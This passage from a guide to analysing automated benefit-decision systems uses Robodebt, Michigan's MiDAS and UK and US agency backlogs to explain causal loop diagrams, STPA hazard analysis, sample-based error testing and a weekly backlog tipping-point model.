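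| Courts | wrong notices → (+) lawsuits → (+) rulings against the agency → (−) notices sent → (+) wrong notices | − (balancing) | Years |

The loops share variables, so a change in one spreads to the others. More notices mean more wrong notices, which prompt the calls. Wrong notices also bring in money from people who pay what they don't owe, which strengthens the money loop.

In the calls loop, each repeat call leaves the clerks less time for everyone else. A clerk with four minutes instead of fifteen tells Dana to upload her payslips, and Dana calls again on Thursday. The loop is reinforcing, although someone glancing at its two minuses might expect it to settle down.

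The agency should be relying on the complaints loop. Sterman points out that every balancing loop has a goal, and recommends writing it on the diagram so that people ask who sets it. Here the goal might be that no more than one notice in a hundred is wrong. If the programmers' only target is the number of notices they send, they have no reason to act on a fault report, and the loop may not work in practice.

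Removing the arrow from complaints to fault reports breaks the complaints loop. Clerks still take and log complaints, and may even cancel some of the debts, but nobody tells the programmers that the software is counting some wages twice. The map then has two reinforcing loops that run in days or months and one balancing loop that takes years. Until a court rules, nothing on the map reduces the number of wrong notices.

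This is roughly what happened in Robodebt after early 2017, when staff could fix more individual debts but the averaging rule stayed. Fixing individual debts can even slow the courts loop, because a person whose debt has disappeared has less reason to sue. Human Services hoped for this effect in Masterton's case.

An agency can look for this gap before launch by sending a made-up complaint through its process and seeing where it stops. If the process ends with a letter to the complainant, the link to the programmers is missing. The agency could add that link by having clerks record why they cancel each notice, sending the programmers a weekly count of the reasons, and giving a named person authority to change the rule. Software that learns from past cases would need another loop on the map, because its decisions return to it as inputs (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023).

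### Finding unsafe decisions with STPA

The diagram doesn't show who is responsible for each task. "Corrections to the rule" might belong to three departments or to none. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) adds this information. Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher, developed it from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when no part has broken.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to signal that it had landed, so that the software could shut off the engines. The legs also set off the sensors when they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the engines shut off 40 metres above the ground even though the sensors and the software both worked as specified.

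*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) extends Leveson's approach to algorithmic decisions, including those of public agencies. It lists four things that any controller, human or software, needs: a goal that includes safety limits, the ability to act, the ability to observe the results, and an accurate model of what it controls. Dobbe applies the list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, so nobody had set limits to prevent that harm.

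An STPA of Dana's agency would begin with the losses, meaning outcomes the people involved can't accept. Examples include a person paying money they don't owe and the agency losing the public's trust.

The analyst next lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. One hazard is that the agency demands a debt it has not established. A software bug is only a possible cause of a hazard, and naming causes this early makes it easy to miss others. The agency can't control whether Dana has savings, so the analyst assumes the worst case, in which the $900 is her rent. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the agency must not demand a debt it has not established. A second constraint is that if the agency does send such a demand, it must find and withdraw it before anyone pays.

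The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls whom. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. At the agency, a minister directs the programme manager, the manager controls the matching rule, and the software applies the rule to the public. An arrow shows only that a channel exists. People may still ignore a command or never send the feedback.

Leveson and Thomas write that drawing this structure is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback to choose safely, or feedback that goes to someone who can't use it. Dana's agency has both flaws. The manager can suspend the rule but sees only weekly totals of notices and money, while the clerk hears every day what is wrong and can't change anything.

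After that, the analyst goes through each command and lists the ways it could be unsafe. There are four types:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The manager does not suspend the rule while it is counting wages twice |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The software sends a notice when two records differ only in the spelling of an employer's name |
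| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agency starts deducting money before anyone has read the person's reply |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agency goes on deducting after the person has repaid the debt |

Each entry needs a context, since sending a notice is harmless when the debt is real. The context must be the actual situation, not what the controller believes. For example, "The manager does not suspend the rule because the complaints look exaggerated" includes a reason for the unsafe action, which belongs in the final step.

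In that step, the analyst writes scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. The manager might leave the rule running while it counts wages twice because the clerks have no way to report the fault, or because their reports arrive once a quarter. The manager might also read the reports and conclude that people are making excuses, or believe that last month's repair worked. In other scenarios, the manager gives the right command but it fails. For example, the manager suspends the rule, but a debt collector keeps working from last month's list. That scenario leads to a requirement that every suspension reach the collector the same day.

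A reporting form won't help if clerks don't use it. Dobbe says people commonly avoid reporting systems because the form is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear that someone will use the report against them. Each of these reasons is also a scenario. Beginners tend to get stuck at this step, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios that makes gaps easier to find.

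### What a Dutch algorithm register left off the map

Dutch authorities publish registers of the algorithms they use, partly so that the public can check on them. One city's register lists 18 systems in use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how much of one of these systems, Avola, someone could map from its register entry. Avola turns welfare law into computer rules and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant qualifies for benefits.

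The eight participants were four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations. Six of them did the mapping, two from the city and all four outsiders. The researchers drew a first map from the register, added some parts they knew from other public documents, and printed it on a large sheet. They held two three-hour workshops, one for city staff and one for the outsiders. Each participant spent 40 minutes alone marking what was missing or unclear and another 40 comparing notes with the others. The researchers then merged the six maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

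Participants added different things to the map depending on where they worked. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve the systems. Civil society participants added complaint channels missing from the register, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. The ombudsman's staff added the least, and one of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

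The register stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. In the researchers' first scenario, Avola gives wrong advice because a citizen's record is out of date, and the caseworker accepts it because they trust a program that "implements the law". A civil society participant pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and agreeing with Avola is less work if they have to justify any disagreement to quality assurance staff.

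The second scenario concerns the complaint that might follow, which the city passes to the caseworker responsible for the case. According to the city's own human rights assessment of Avola, nobody tracked error measures, so staff may settle complaints one by one and never add them up. A single fault behind fifty complaints would then look like fifty separate problems, and nobody would ask the developer for a change. Dana's agency lacked this link between complaints and changes to the system, and the study shows only that the city could lack it too.

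The register listed two risk assessments by the city but not who took part or what they found. It also had no error rates or explanation of how the city handles complaints in practice. City staff let the researchers read the human rights assessment, which described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city can't know that errors are marginal if it doesn't count them. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they suggest that the city lacked the expertise or resources for a better assessment.

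No caseworkers, benefit applicants or developers took part in the study, so its scenarios come from people who neither use Avola nor depend on it. The developer, for instance, may test Avola thoroughly without the city recording it. The study is better evidence about the register than about Avola itself. An outsider who has only the register entry can't tell whether complaints ever lead to a correction, and would have to ask the city how many errors it has counted and where complaints go.

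### Choosing a method

A causal loop diagram is the better choice when the worry is what will grow, and when much of the system is outside anyone's control, such as how quickly courts work or how much voters like hearing about recovered money. The diagram is also quick to make. Alberta CoLab suggests about an hour for a group of up to five.

STPA suits a team that has to write requirements or decide who must be able to suspend a rule. It works best before the design is settled, while adding a feedback channel is still easy, and it needs people who know how the work gets done. It is less suited to problems like the money loop, where the programme can grow even when everyone does their job properly. A team with time for both could draw the loops first and then use STPA on the balancing ones, because it relies on those to correct mistakes.

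Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and others too. But they are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops for details. Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where the parties usually agree on what counts as an accident. In a debt programme, a minister and a recipient may disagree about whether a hasty demand is a loss at all. Dobbe warns that such models can entrench existing power relations, and argues that vulnerable people should have a say in the process.

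The results of both methods also depend on who draws the maps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which used STPA to study AI coding agents, notes that different analysts with the same sources would probably draw different control structures and list different hazards. The differences among the Dutch participants support this. An agency can make use of such differences by having its phone staff and its programmers draw separate maps. If the programmers' map has an arrow for fault reports and the phone staff's map doesn't, the agency should find out whether anyone has ever sent a report.

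Neither kind of map shows how strong a loop is. STPA assumes the worst case by design, so a list of forty unsafe actions doesn't show which are likely. A causal loop diagram gives the direction of each effect but not its size. If 100 unresolved calls at one agency lead to 50 more, those lead to 25, and so on, the total never passes 200 and the agency can cope. If 100 calls at another agency lead to 110 more and those lead to 121, the queue keeps growing until people give up. Both agencies would draw the same diagram, and they could see the difference only with a numerical model of the workload.

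## Testing the decision rule before it is used

Wrong notices cause most of the loops at Dana's agency, so nobody can estimate the workload without estimating how many notices will be wrong. A small team can do this before launch by working out some cases by hand and comparing the answers with the software's. In 2014, Human Services had a comparison like this that found differences in more than 95% of averaged debts, but it launched Robodebt anyway. Michigan's unemployment agency checked its cases only after its software had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

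### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no income. Income above an illustrative allowance of A$150 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents per dollar. The person therefore qualifies for the full payment and receives it.

The tax record shows one number for the year, which is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Averaging divides it by 26 and puts A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefit. The supposed overpayment in each of those fortnights is

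(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,525, though the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates the person's income in the fortnights they worked, but this doesn't reduce the false debt, because they claimed no benefit then.

Someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight has the same annual total, and averaging leaves their income unchanged. If testers try the rule only on people with steady jobs, it will pass every time. Averaging can also miss real overpayments, as the last row shows:

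| Income pattern | Correct reduction in benefit over the year | Reduction after averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 every fortnight, on benefit all year | A$11,050 | A$11,050 | None |
| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing for 13 on benefit | A$0 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 too much |
| A$300 every second fortnight, on benefit all year | A$975 | A$0 | A$975 too little |

Robodebt averaged income over the dates of employment that the employer had reported, so correct dates would have protected the person in the second row, but the dates were sometimes wrong. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the scheme, describes a woman who left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits. The tax data showed her working there for the whole of the 2010–11 financial year, so the software spread her wages over all of it.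 Her debt came to A$5,874.53, which the department eventually reduced to zero. Similarly, if a student works for two weeks in each holiday, the employer may report one continuous job from the first day to the last.

The woman's debt was one of five in Glenn's report whose total fell from about A$16,200 to about A$1,200 after reassessment. All five came from complaints, so they show how large the errors could be but not how common they were.

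### Mismatched names and silence

People with steady earnings can still get a false debt if the software misreads their records. Human Services' matching rules ignored small differences between employers' names, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" (the Australian form of "Ltd"). But they did not match the nickname "Maccas" to McDonald's, so the software counted the same wages twice.

With the same illustrative allowance, someone who earns and declares A$500 a fortnight should lose A$175 of benefit. Counting the wages twice raises the loss to A$425 and creates a false debt of A$250 a fortnight, or A$6,500 over a year. A test that checked only for averaging errors would miss this double counting.

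Incompatible data also caused the averaging error, because the tax system works in years and the benefit system in fortnights. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) uses Robodebt as an example of a failure at the boundary between two systems, where one produces an estimate and the next treats it as exact. A team can look for such boundaries by labelling every number that enters the rule as measured or estimated.

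The rule also treated a failure to reply as agreement with the tax figure. But Henman reports in *The computer says ‘DEBT’* that Human Services acknowledged that more than 6,500 (about 3%) of the 217,403 notices it had sent by March 2017 went to outdated addresses. Even people who replied didn't always know what they were agreeing to. Glenn describes a security guard with irregular shifts who confirmed his annual income online because the total was correct. He got a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department later cut to zero.

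Other people stay silent because they lack the evidence to challenge a decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers who never got access to the evidence won 1 of 11, while those with at least some access won 101 of 109. Challengers with stronger cases may be more likely to get access, so the gap doesn't show how much the evidence helped. But it suggests that a lack of challenges is poor evidence that decisions are right.

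### When correct arithmetic gives a wrong decision

Glenn concluded in April 2017 that Robodebt's debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time. In that sense the A$5,525 debt is accurate too, because A$425 is the right reduction for someone with an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. Glenn had established that the software calculated correctly when given correct fortnightly figures.

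A test of factual validity compares the decision with the facts, such as the person's earnings in each fortnight. A test of legal validity compares what the rule measures with what the law requires. The A$5,525 debt fails both tests, even though the software has no bug.

Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of people who got a letter turned out to owe nothing once they had explained the discrepancy, which was similar to the 17% to 26% under the old manual process. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the old debts normally rested on payroll records, while under Robodebt the other 80% included everyone whose income the software had averaged.

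Robodebt had also moved on to less suspicious files, so the share of people who owed nothing should have gone up. It may have stayed at 20% because many of those people couldn't prove they owed nothing.

Human Services told Glenn that it hadn't modelled over-calculated debts. Glenn pointed out that the department therefore couldn't say how many debts were wrong in either direction, or by how much. The 2014 comparison gave only a count of differences, not their size or direction, so answering this would still have meant going back to the individual cases.

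### How Michigan's software found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to unemployment claimants in October 2013. Until August 2015, it could determine that a claimant had committed fraud, set the penalty and start collecting the money without anyone at the state unemployment agency looking at the case.

Michigan's claimants reported their income by the week, but the software used employers' wage records for a whole quarter. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that the software spread these wages evenly over every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Suppose someone earns US$7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and truthfully claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging assigns US$600 to each week, so the person appears to have hidden wages in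 all seven weeks of claims.

According to the court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020), the software then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If the claimant missed the deadline, the software recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. If the claimant did reply, some of the multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

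Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that results from an intentional and material misrepresentation, as the court noted in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. The program could not determine whether a misrepresentation was intentional.

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the software sent a demand for the money and, if they didn't pay, intercepted their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo had claimed benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014 an agency employee opened a fraud case, and the software posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she wasn't checking because she no longer claimed benefits. A year later, because she hadn't answered, the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her US$7,095 plus a penalty of US$28,380.

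The state's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended averaging wages only when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also wanted a clearer questionnaire and software that would recommend decisions for an examiner to review. The agency's new form instead left out any warning that silence would lead to a finding of fraud. But CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

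Nobody seems to have made a proper legal check. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, did not review whether averaging was legal, according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). He says he advised against the fraud rules and that his advice was not followed. By April 2015, the number of appeals waiting for a judge had reached a peak of more than 26,000, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings that August, after staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often. In November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the practice had violated federal rules.

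### What Michigan's error rates count

Accounts of MiDAS usually give its error rate as 93%. The agency's director was still using this figure for its false fraud findings in a letter to the state's auditor (Dale, 2023). The figure comes from an early stage of the agency's own review, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results, and *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives an interim count of cases with some staff involvement.

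| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, early results | 22,427 | 93% | Associated Press |
| Decided by computer, final results | 40,195 | 85% | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| Some staff involvement, interim results | 14,454 | 47.5% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| Referred to an investigator, final results | 22,589 | 44% | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |

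In the combined final results, the agency reversed about 44,000 (70%) of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had settled another 4,955.

In most reversed cases, the agency said, the claimant still owed money for an overpayment but had not intended to commit fraud. In such cases, the software had correctly identified the overpayment but wrongly imposed a penalty, which could be four times as large. A test that checked only the overpayments would have marked these cases as correct.

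Among the cases with some staff involvement, wage averaging accounted for 72% of the first 6,872 reversals. The Department of Labor had disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers didn't. Some of the claimants may have hidden wages, but the agency could not prove it.

Cases that went to an investigator were reversed much less often than those the computer decided alone. This doesn't show how much the investigators helped, since they may have received different kinds of cases. Staff could also repeat the software's mistakes by applying the same rules when making fraud findings.

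### How the Michigan lawsuits ended

The first federal lawsuit ended in early 2017, when the agency agreed to review the fraud findings, attribute wages to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). By August it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

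Claimants did less well in a second federal case, brought by Cahoo and others. The district court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Sutton (2023), writing for the majority of a federal appeals court in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, then held that two agency supervisors were immune. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that this was too little. The appeals court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and claims against two contractors were still pending.

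A state case, *Bauserman*, ended in compensation. The claimants argued that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had violated their right to due process (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages for such a violation if state law offers no other remedy (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022).

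Three months later the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) dates the final approval to 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people share the money. That is about 6% of the 49,910 people whose cases the agency had reviewed. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that a 2019 ruling had reduced the number who could claim.

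### Check the law first

A test of a new rule should begin with its legal authority, because this costs little and a low error rate can't make an unlawful rule lawful. The team writes down each thing the law requires and puts beside it what the rule uses:

| What the law requires | What the rule used |
|---|---|
| Australia: the income a person had in that fortnight | Income over a longer period, divided evenly |
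| Michigan: an overpayment | A quarter's wages, divided evenly over its weeks |
| Michigan: an intentional misrepresentation | A missed deadline, or certain answers on a form |

If the two sides of a row don't match, the team has to change the rule before testing anything else. General permission to use a computer isn't enough. Australian law let Human Services automate its decisions, but not treat averaged income as proof of a debt. A lawyer outside the project should give the answer in writing, and whoever approves the launch should see it. This did not happen with Robodebt.

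### Rebuild a sample of cases by hand

The team next draws cases at random from everyone the rule would affect. Glenn advised Human Services to include people who had not responded to the first letter, since they were the most likely to have their income averaged. A caseworker decides each case from payslips, bank statements and payroll records, using the agency's legal powers to get them where necessary. The caseworker should not see the software's answer first, because automation bias could bring their own answer closer to it.

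Some debts will no longer have records to check them against. The team should count these debts as unproven, because counting them as correct would build the reversed burden of proof into the test.

The test also needs extra cases from people with irregular income. Suppose a programme will send 8,000 notices to steady earners, of which 2% are wrong, and 2,000 to irregular earners, of which 60% are wrong. A random sample of 400 notices would include only about 80 to irregular earners. Taking 200 from each group gives a much better estimate of the error rate for irregular earners, who are at greatest risk.

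The team must then weight each group by its true share of the programme. The sample of 400 would contain about 4 + 120 = 124 errors, or 31%, but the error rate for the whole programme is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%. The team should publish both groups' rates alongside this total, because it is far from the rate in either group.

The team records the size and direction of each error. If half of the debts are A$1,000 too high and half are A$1,000 too low, the average error is zero even though every debt is wrong. The team also needs to count errors in penalties and fraud findings separately, as Michigan's reversals show.

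### How many cases to check

If a random sample of 400 cases contains 80 errors, the estimated error rate is 20%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.039

or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The size of the programme hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 400 is about as informative for 20,000 notices as for 783,000.

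If a team checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 1%. At a 1% error rate, the chance that all 300 decisions are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the scale Human Services planned for 2016–17, a 1% error rate would affect about 7,800 people. If the team finds one error, it needs a sample of about 475 cases to support the same 1% limit. The team should choose the limit before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them.

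These calculations account only for chance in which cases were sampled. They assume that the caseworkers' answers are right and that the sample resembles the people who will get the notices. A rule that is correct in all 300 cases drawn from steady earners could still often be wrong for casual workers.

A much smaller sample is enough to detect a very bad rule. If 85% of decisions are wrong, as in the final results for Michigan's computer-only cases, the chance that ten randomly drawn decisions are all correct is about six in a billion. Even the larger sample of 400 files would have been practical in Australia, since Human Services' compliance staff could have checked it in roughly a week at their old pace of 20,000 files a year.

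### Pilot with a person checking every decision

A pilot can show how people react to a letter or a website, which old files can't. The software drafts real decisions, and a person checks each one before it goes out. The aim is to find out how many are right, but Robodebt's 2015 pilot didn't measure this. It found that 69.6% of reviews produced a debt, with an average of A$2,546. However, 40% of recipients made contact, and half of those went ahead with the tax figures, so only about one recipient in five might have given the department better information.

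Human Services staff then applied the new approach to 100,000 cases, starting in July 2015. Everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to their explanation and enter the right figures. The online system removed this conversation, and Glenn found that the project team had not recognised how much it mattered. Those 100,000 cases were also riskier than the ones that followed, so they were more likely to involve real debts.

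A pilot therefore has to use the same letters, website and mix of people as the planned launch. If the agency later wants to remove the person who checks each decision, it should first do so for a small random group and rebuild those cases by hand too.

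## Checking whether staff can absorb the errors

Once a team has measured how often its rule is wrong, it can estimate how many people will contact the agency about wrong notices and whether the staff can deal with them. Even if the error rate stays the same, the harm can grow each month, because cases the staff can't settle this week are still waiting next week, when the software sends out more wrong notices. Some of the people waiting call again, while overworked clerks make mistakes or quit.

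### A weekly model of the backlog

The numbers in this example are invented, and the agency is not Dana's. It sends 10,000 notices a week, 20% of them are wrong, and half of the people who get a wrong notice make contact. The number of new cases each week, A, is

A = 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1,000

The staff can normally settle K = 1,200 cases a week, so on paper they have room for 200 more.

The backlog, B, is the number of people waiting. As it grows, staff settle fewer cases. Each waiting person makes an average of r repeat contacts a week, which are assumed for simplicity to take as long as settling a case. The backlog also leads to mistakes, sick leave and resignations, which reduce the agency's capacity by d cases a week for each person waiting. If r and d are both 0.05, staff settle ten fewer cases a week for every 100 people waiting.

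Staff therefore settle K − rB − dB cases, and next week's backlog is

B + A − (K − rB − dB) = (1 + r + d)B + A − K

The backlog stays the same if (r + d)B equals K − A, because the people waiting then use up exactly the spare capacity. This happens at the tipping point:

(K − A) ÷ (r + d) = 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 cases

Below 2,000 the backlog shrinks, and above it the backlog grows:

| Week | Starting from 1,500 | Starting from 2,500 |
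|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,450 | 2,550 |
| 2 | 1,395 | 2,605 |
| 4 | 1,268 | 2,732 |
| 8 | 928 | 3,072 |
| 12 | 431 | 3,569 |
| 15 | 0 | 4,089 |

The software, the staff and the error rate are the same in both columns. In the first week each backlog changes by only 50 cases, which a manager could easily attribute to chance. After that, each backlog's distance from 2,000 cases grows by 10% a week. The reinforcing loop works in both directions, since a shorter queue means fewer repeat calls and leaves staff more time to shorten it further.

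If A is larger than K, no backlog is safe. With 25% errors, A would be 1,250, and the queue would grow even if nobody was waiting at the start.

The straight-line relationship holds only over a limited range. Taken literally, it means staff would settle nothing once 12,000 people were waiting. Well before that, people would stop calling or pay what they didn't owe, and managers would bring in temporary workers. A small backlog might even make staff work faster. The model is useful for judging how close an agency is to trouble, but not for forecasting its backlog a year ahead.

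### How one bad week can tip the system

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built a more detailed model of overload from studies of disasters such as the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife. In their model, interruptions pile up until people resolve them, and people work faster under moderate pressure but more slowly under heavy pressure. The system recovered when the researchers raised the rate of interruptions by 100% for one simulated minute, but when they raised it by 120% for the same period, performance collapsed and stayed low even after the extra interruptions stopped.

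The agency can tip in the same way. Suppose 1,500 people are waiting when a glitch doubles the week's mailing to 20,000 notices. The backlog jumps to 2,450 and keeps growing after the mailings return to normal. Anyone who investigates two months later will find the usual number of notices and the usual error rate.

Sending notices in large batches is also risky. If the agency sends 40,000 notices every fourth week instead of 10,000 every week, the average stays the same, but the backlog just before each mailing has to be below about 530, instead of 2,000, for the agency to work it off. The agency can avoid this cheaply by spreading out the mailings.

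Rudolph and Repenning found that extra capacity moves the tipping point but doesn't remove it, as long as unfinished work accumulates and eventually slows people down. Their model covers emergencies that last minutes or hours, and they acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often don't find the same pattern. At a benefit agency, the case for a tipping point therefore depends less on stress than on repeat calls, rework and departures, all of which the agency can count.

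### Four ways to move the tipping point

An agency can send fewer notices, make fewer errors, hire more staff, or let clerks settle a case at the first contact. The last column of the table shows how long each change would take to clear a backlog of 2,500.

| Change | A | K | r + d | Tipping point | Weeks to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.1 | 2,000 | Never |
| 9,000 notices instead of 10,000 | 900 | 1,200 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 19 |
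| 18% errors instead of 20% | 900 | 1,200 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 19 |
| Enough new staff for 100 more cases | 1,000 | 1,300 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 19 |
| Authority to settle, which halves repeat contacts | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.075 | 2,667 | 39 |
| Authority to settle, which also lets staff close 100 more cases | 1,000 | 1,300 | 0.075 | 4,000 | 14 |

Small changes have large effects here because the agency has so little spare capacity. Cutting notices by a tenth raises the tipping point by half.

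Sending fewer notices is usually the fastest option, since a manager can do it this week. It also reduces calls about correct notices, which the model leaves out but staff still have to answer. Fixing the rule takes longer, but the agency can then keep sending as many notices as before. Both changes help the 1,000 people a week who get a wrong notice and never call, while extra staff and more authority don't.

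New staff take time to become useful. A new claims representative at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) typically needs two years to learn the job, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. Capacity may even fall at first if experienced clerks have to train the new hires.

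Authority to settle a case, which Dana's clerk lacked, helps most if it also saves staff time. If it only reduces repeat calls, it barely helps the agency keep up, and it can't be enough when new cases arrive faster than staff can settle them.

Every option becomes less effective the longer the agency waits. A backlog of 2,500 passes 3,000 in the eighth week, and after that, moving the tipping point to 3,000 is no longer enough. By week 15, when 4,089 people are waiting, the agency would need a much bigger change. If it stopped sending notices altogether and no more calls came in about old ones, the staff could clear that backlog in five weeks.

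### Why a website may only hide the demand

Suppose the agency takes its phone number off the notices and tells people to use a website, and contacts fall from 1,000 a week to 500. The formula then gives a tipping point of 7,000, which is correct only if the other 500 people solved their problem online. If they gave up, the software is still sending 2,000 wrong notices a week, and some of them will contact the agency when it starts deducting money. By then their cases may be appeals, which take longer than a phone call.

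The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has tried to move people online. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports that HMRC deflected nearly a third of calls in the first 11 months of 2023–24 by playing callers a message about its online services and sometimes then ending the call. HMRC didn't know how many of these callers then resolved their query online. In its 2022 survey, 69% of those who had used both the phone and online services had called because they couldn't resolve the issue online.

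A good website reduces the work, but HMRC's digital services suited simple tasks best. About 60% of HMRC's transactions with customers were digital, and 83% of people who answered a survey after using a digital service were satisfied. When the auditors tested HMRC's digital assistant, about half of their sample queries would have needed an adviser, including questions about tax on several jobs. A simple rule is also most likely to get debts wrong for people with several jobs or irregular work.

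HMRC also measures "failure demand", which covers calls caused by its own mistakes and delays, by customers' errors, and by people checking on progress. It estimated that failure demand made up 72% of calls in 2023–24, up from 65% in 2018–19. Over the same period, the average wait for callers who reached an adviser rose from five minutes to nearly 23.

Longer waits may have led to more of these calls, as the model would predict, but the figures can't prove it. The 72% is also much broader than r, because it includes people calling for the first time. Progress checks, which made up at least 13% of calls, are closer to what r measures. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that failure demand includes errors by customers and employers, and that some of these calls are essential for helping people pay the right tax (Parallel Parliament, *Revenue and Customs*, 2025).

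Some evidence suggests that capacity is falling too. HMRC's advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, and calls took 21% longer. One possible reason, according to the National Audit Office, is that people raise more issues when they finally get through. Another is that simple queries had moved online, which would make the remaining calls longer on average even if staff were not overloaded.

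HMRC's phone service has since recovered. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Answers More Calls, Lags in Written Responses* (2025) reports that HMRC handled 83.7% of callers who wanted an adviser in April–June 2025, up from 57.5% a year earlier. The government had given it money for more advisers. According to the headline, its written responses lagged.

### How Social Security's backlog made its errors larger

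SSA, which pays retirement and disability benefits, is a useful recent case because auditors have examined both its backlog and its debt notices. Its eight processing centres handle cases that its software can't complete.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Reducing Processing Centers' Pending Actions* (2024) found that the centres' backlog grew from 3.2 million actions in the 2018 financial year to 4.6 million in 2023. By February 2024 it had reached a record 5.2 million. SSA still met its target in four of those six years, because it set each year's target at the backlog it expected.

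The errors grew while cases were in the backlog. In June 2021, SSA learned that it had overpaid a disability beneficiary by about US$9,000. It took no action to collect the money until May 2023, when the debt had reached about US$62,000. The auditors estimated that incorrect payments in the backlog came to US$534 million when SSA could first have dealt with them, and about US$1.1 billion by the time of the audit. This estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 139 cases, and one debt of US$62,000 is equal to about half of all the overpayments in that sample. It is still clear that delay enlarges a debt, and the weekly model leaves this out by treating every case as the same size.

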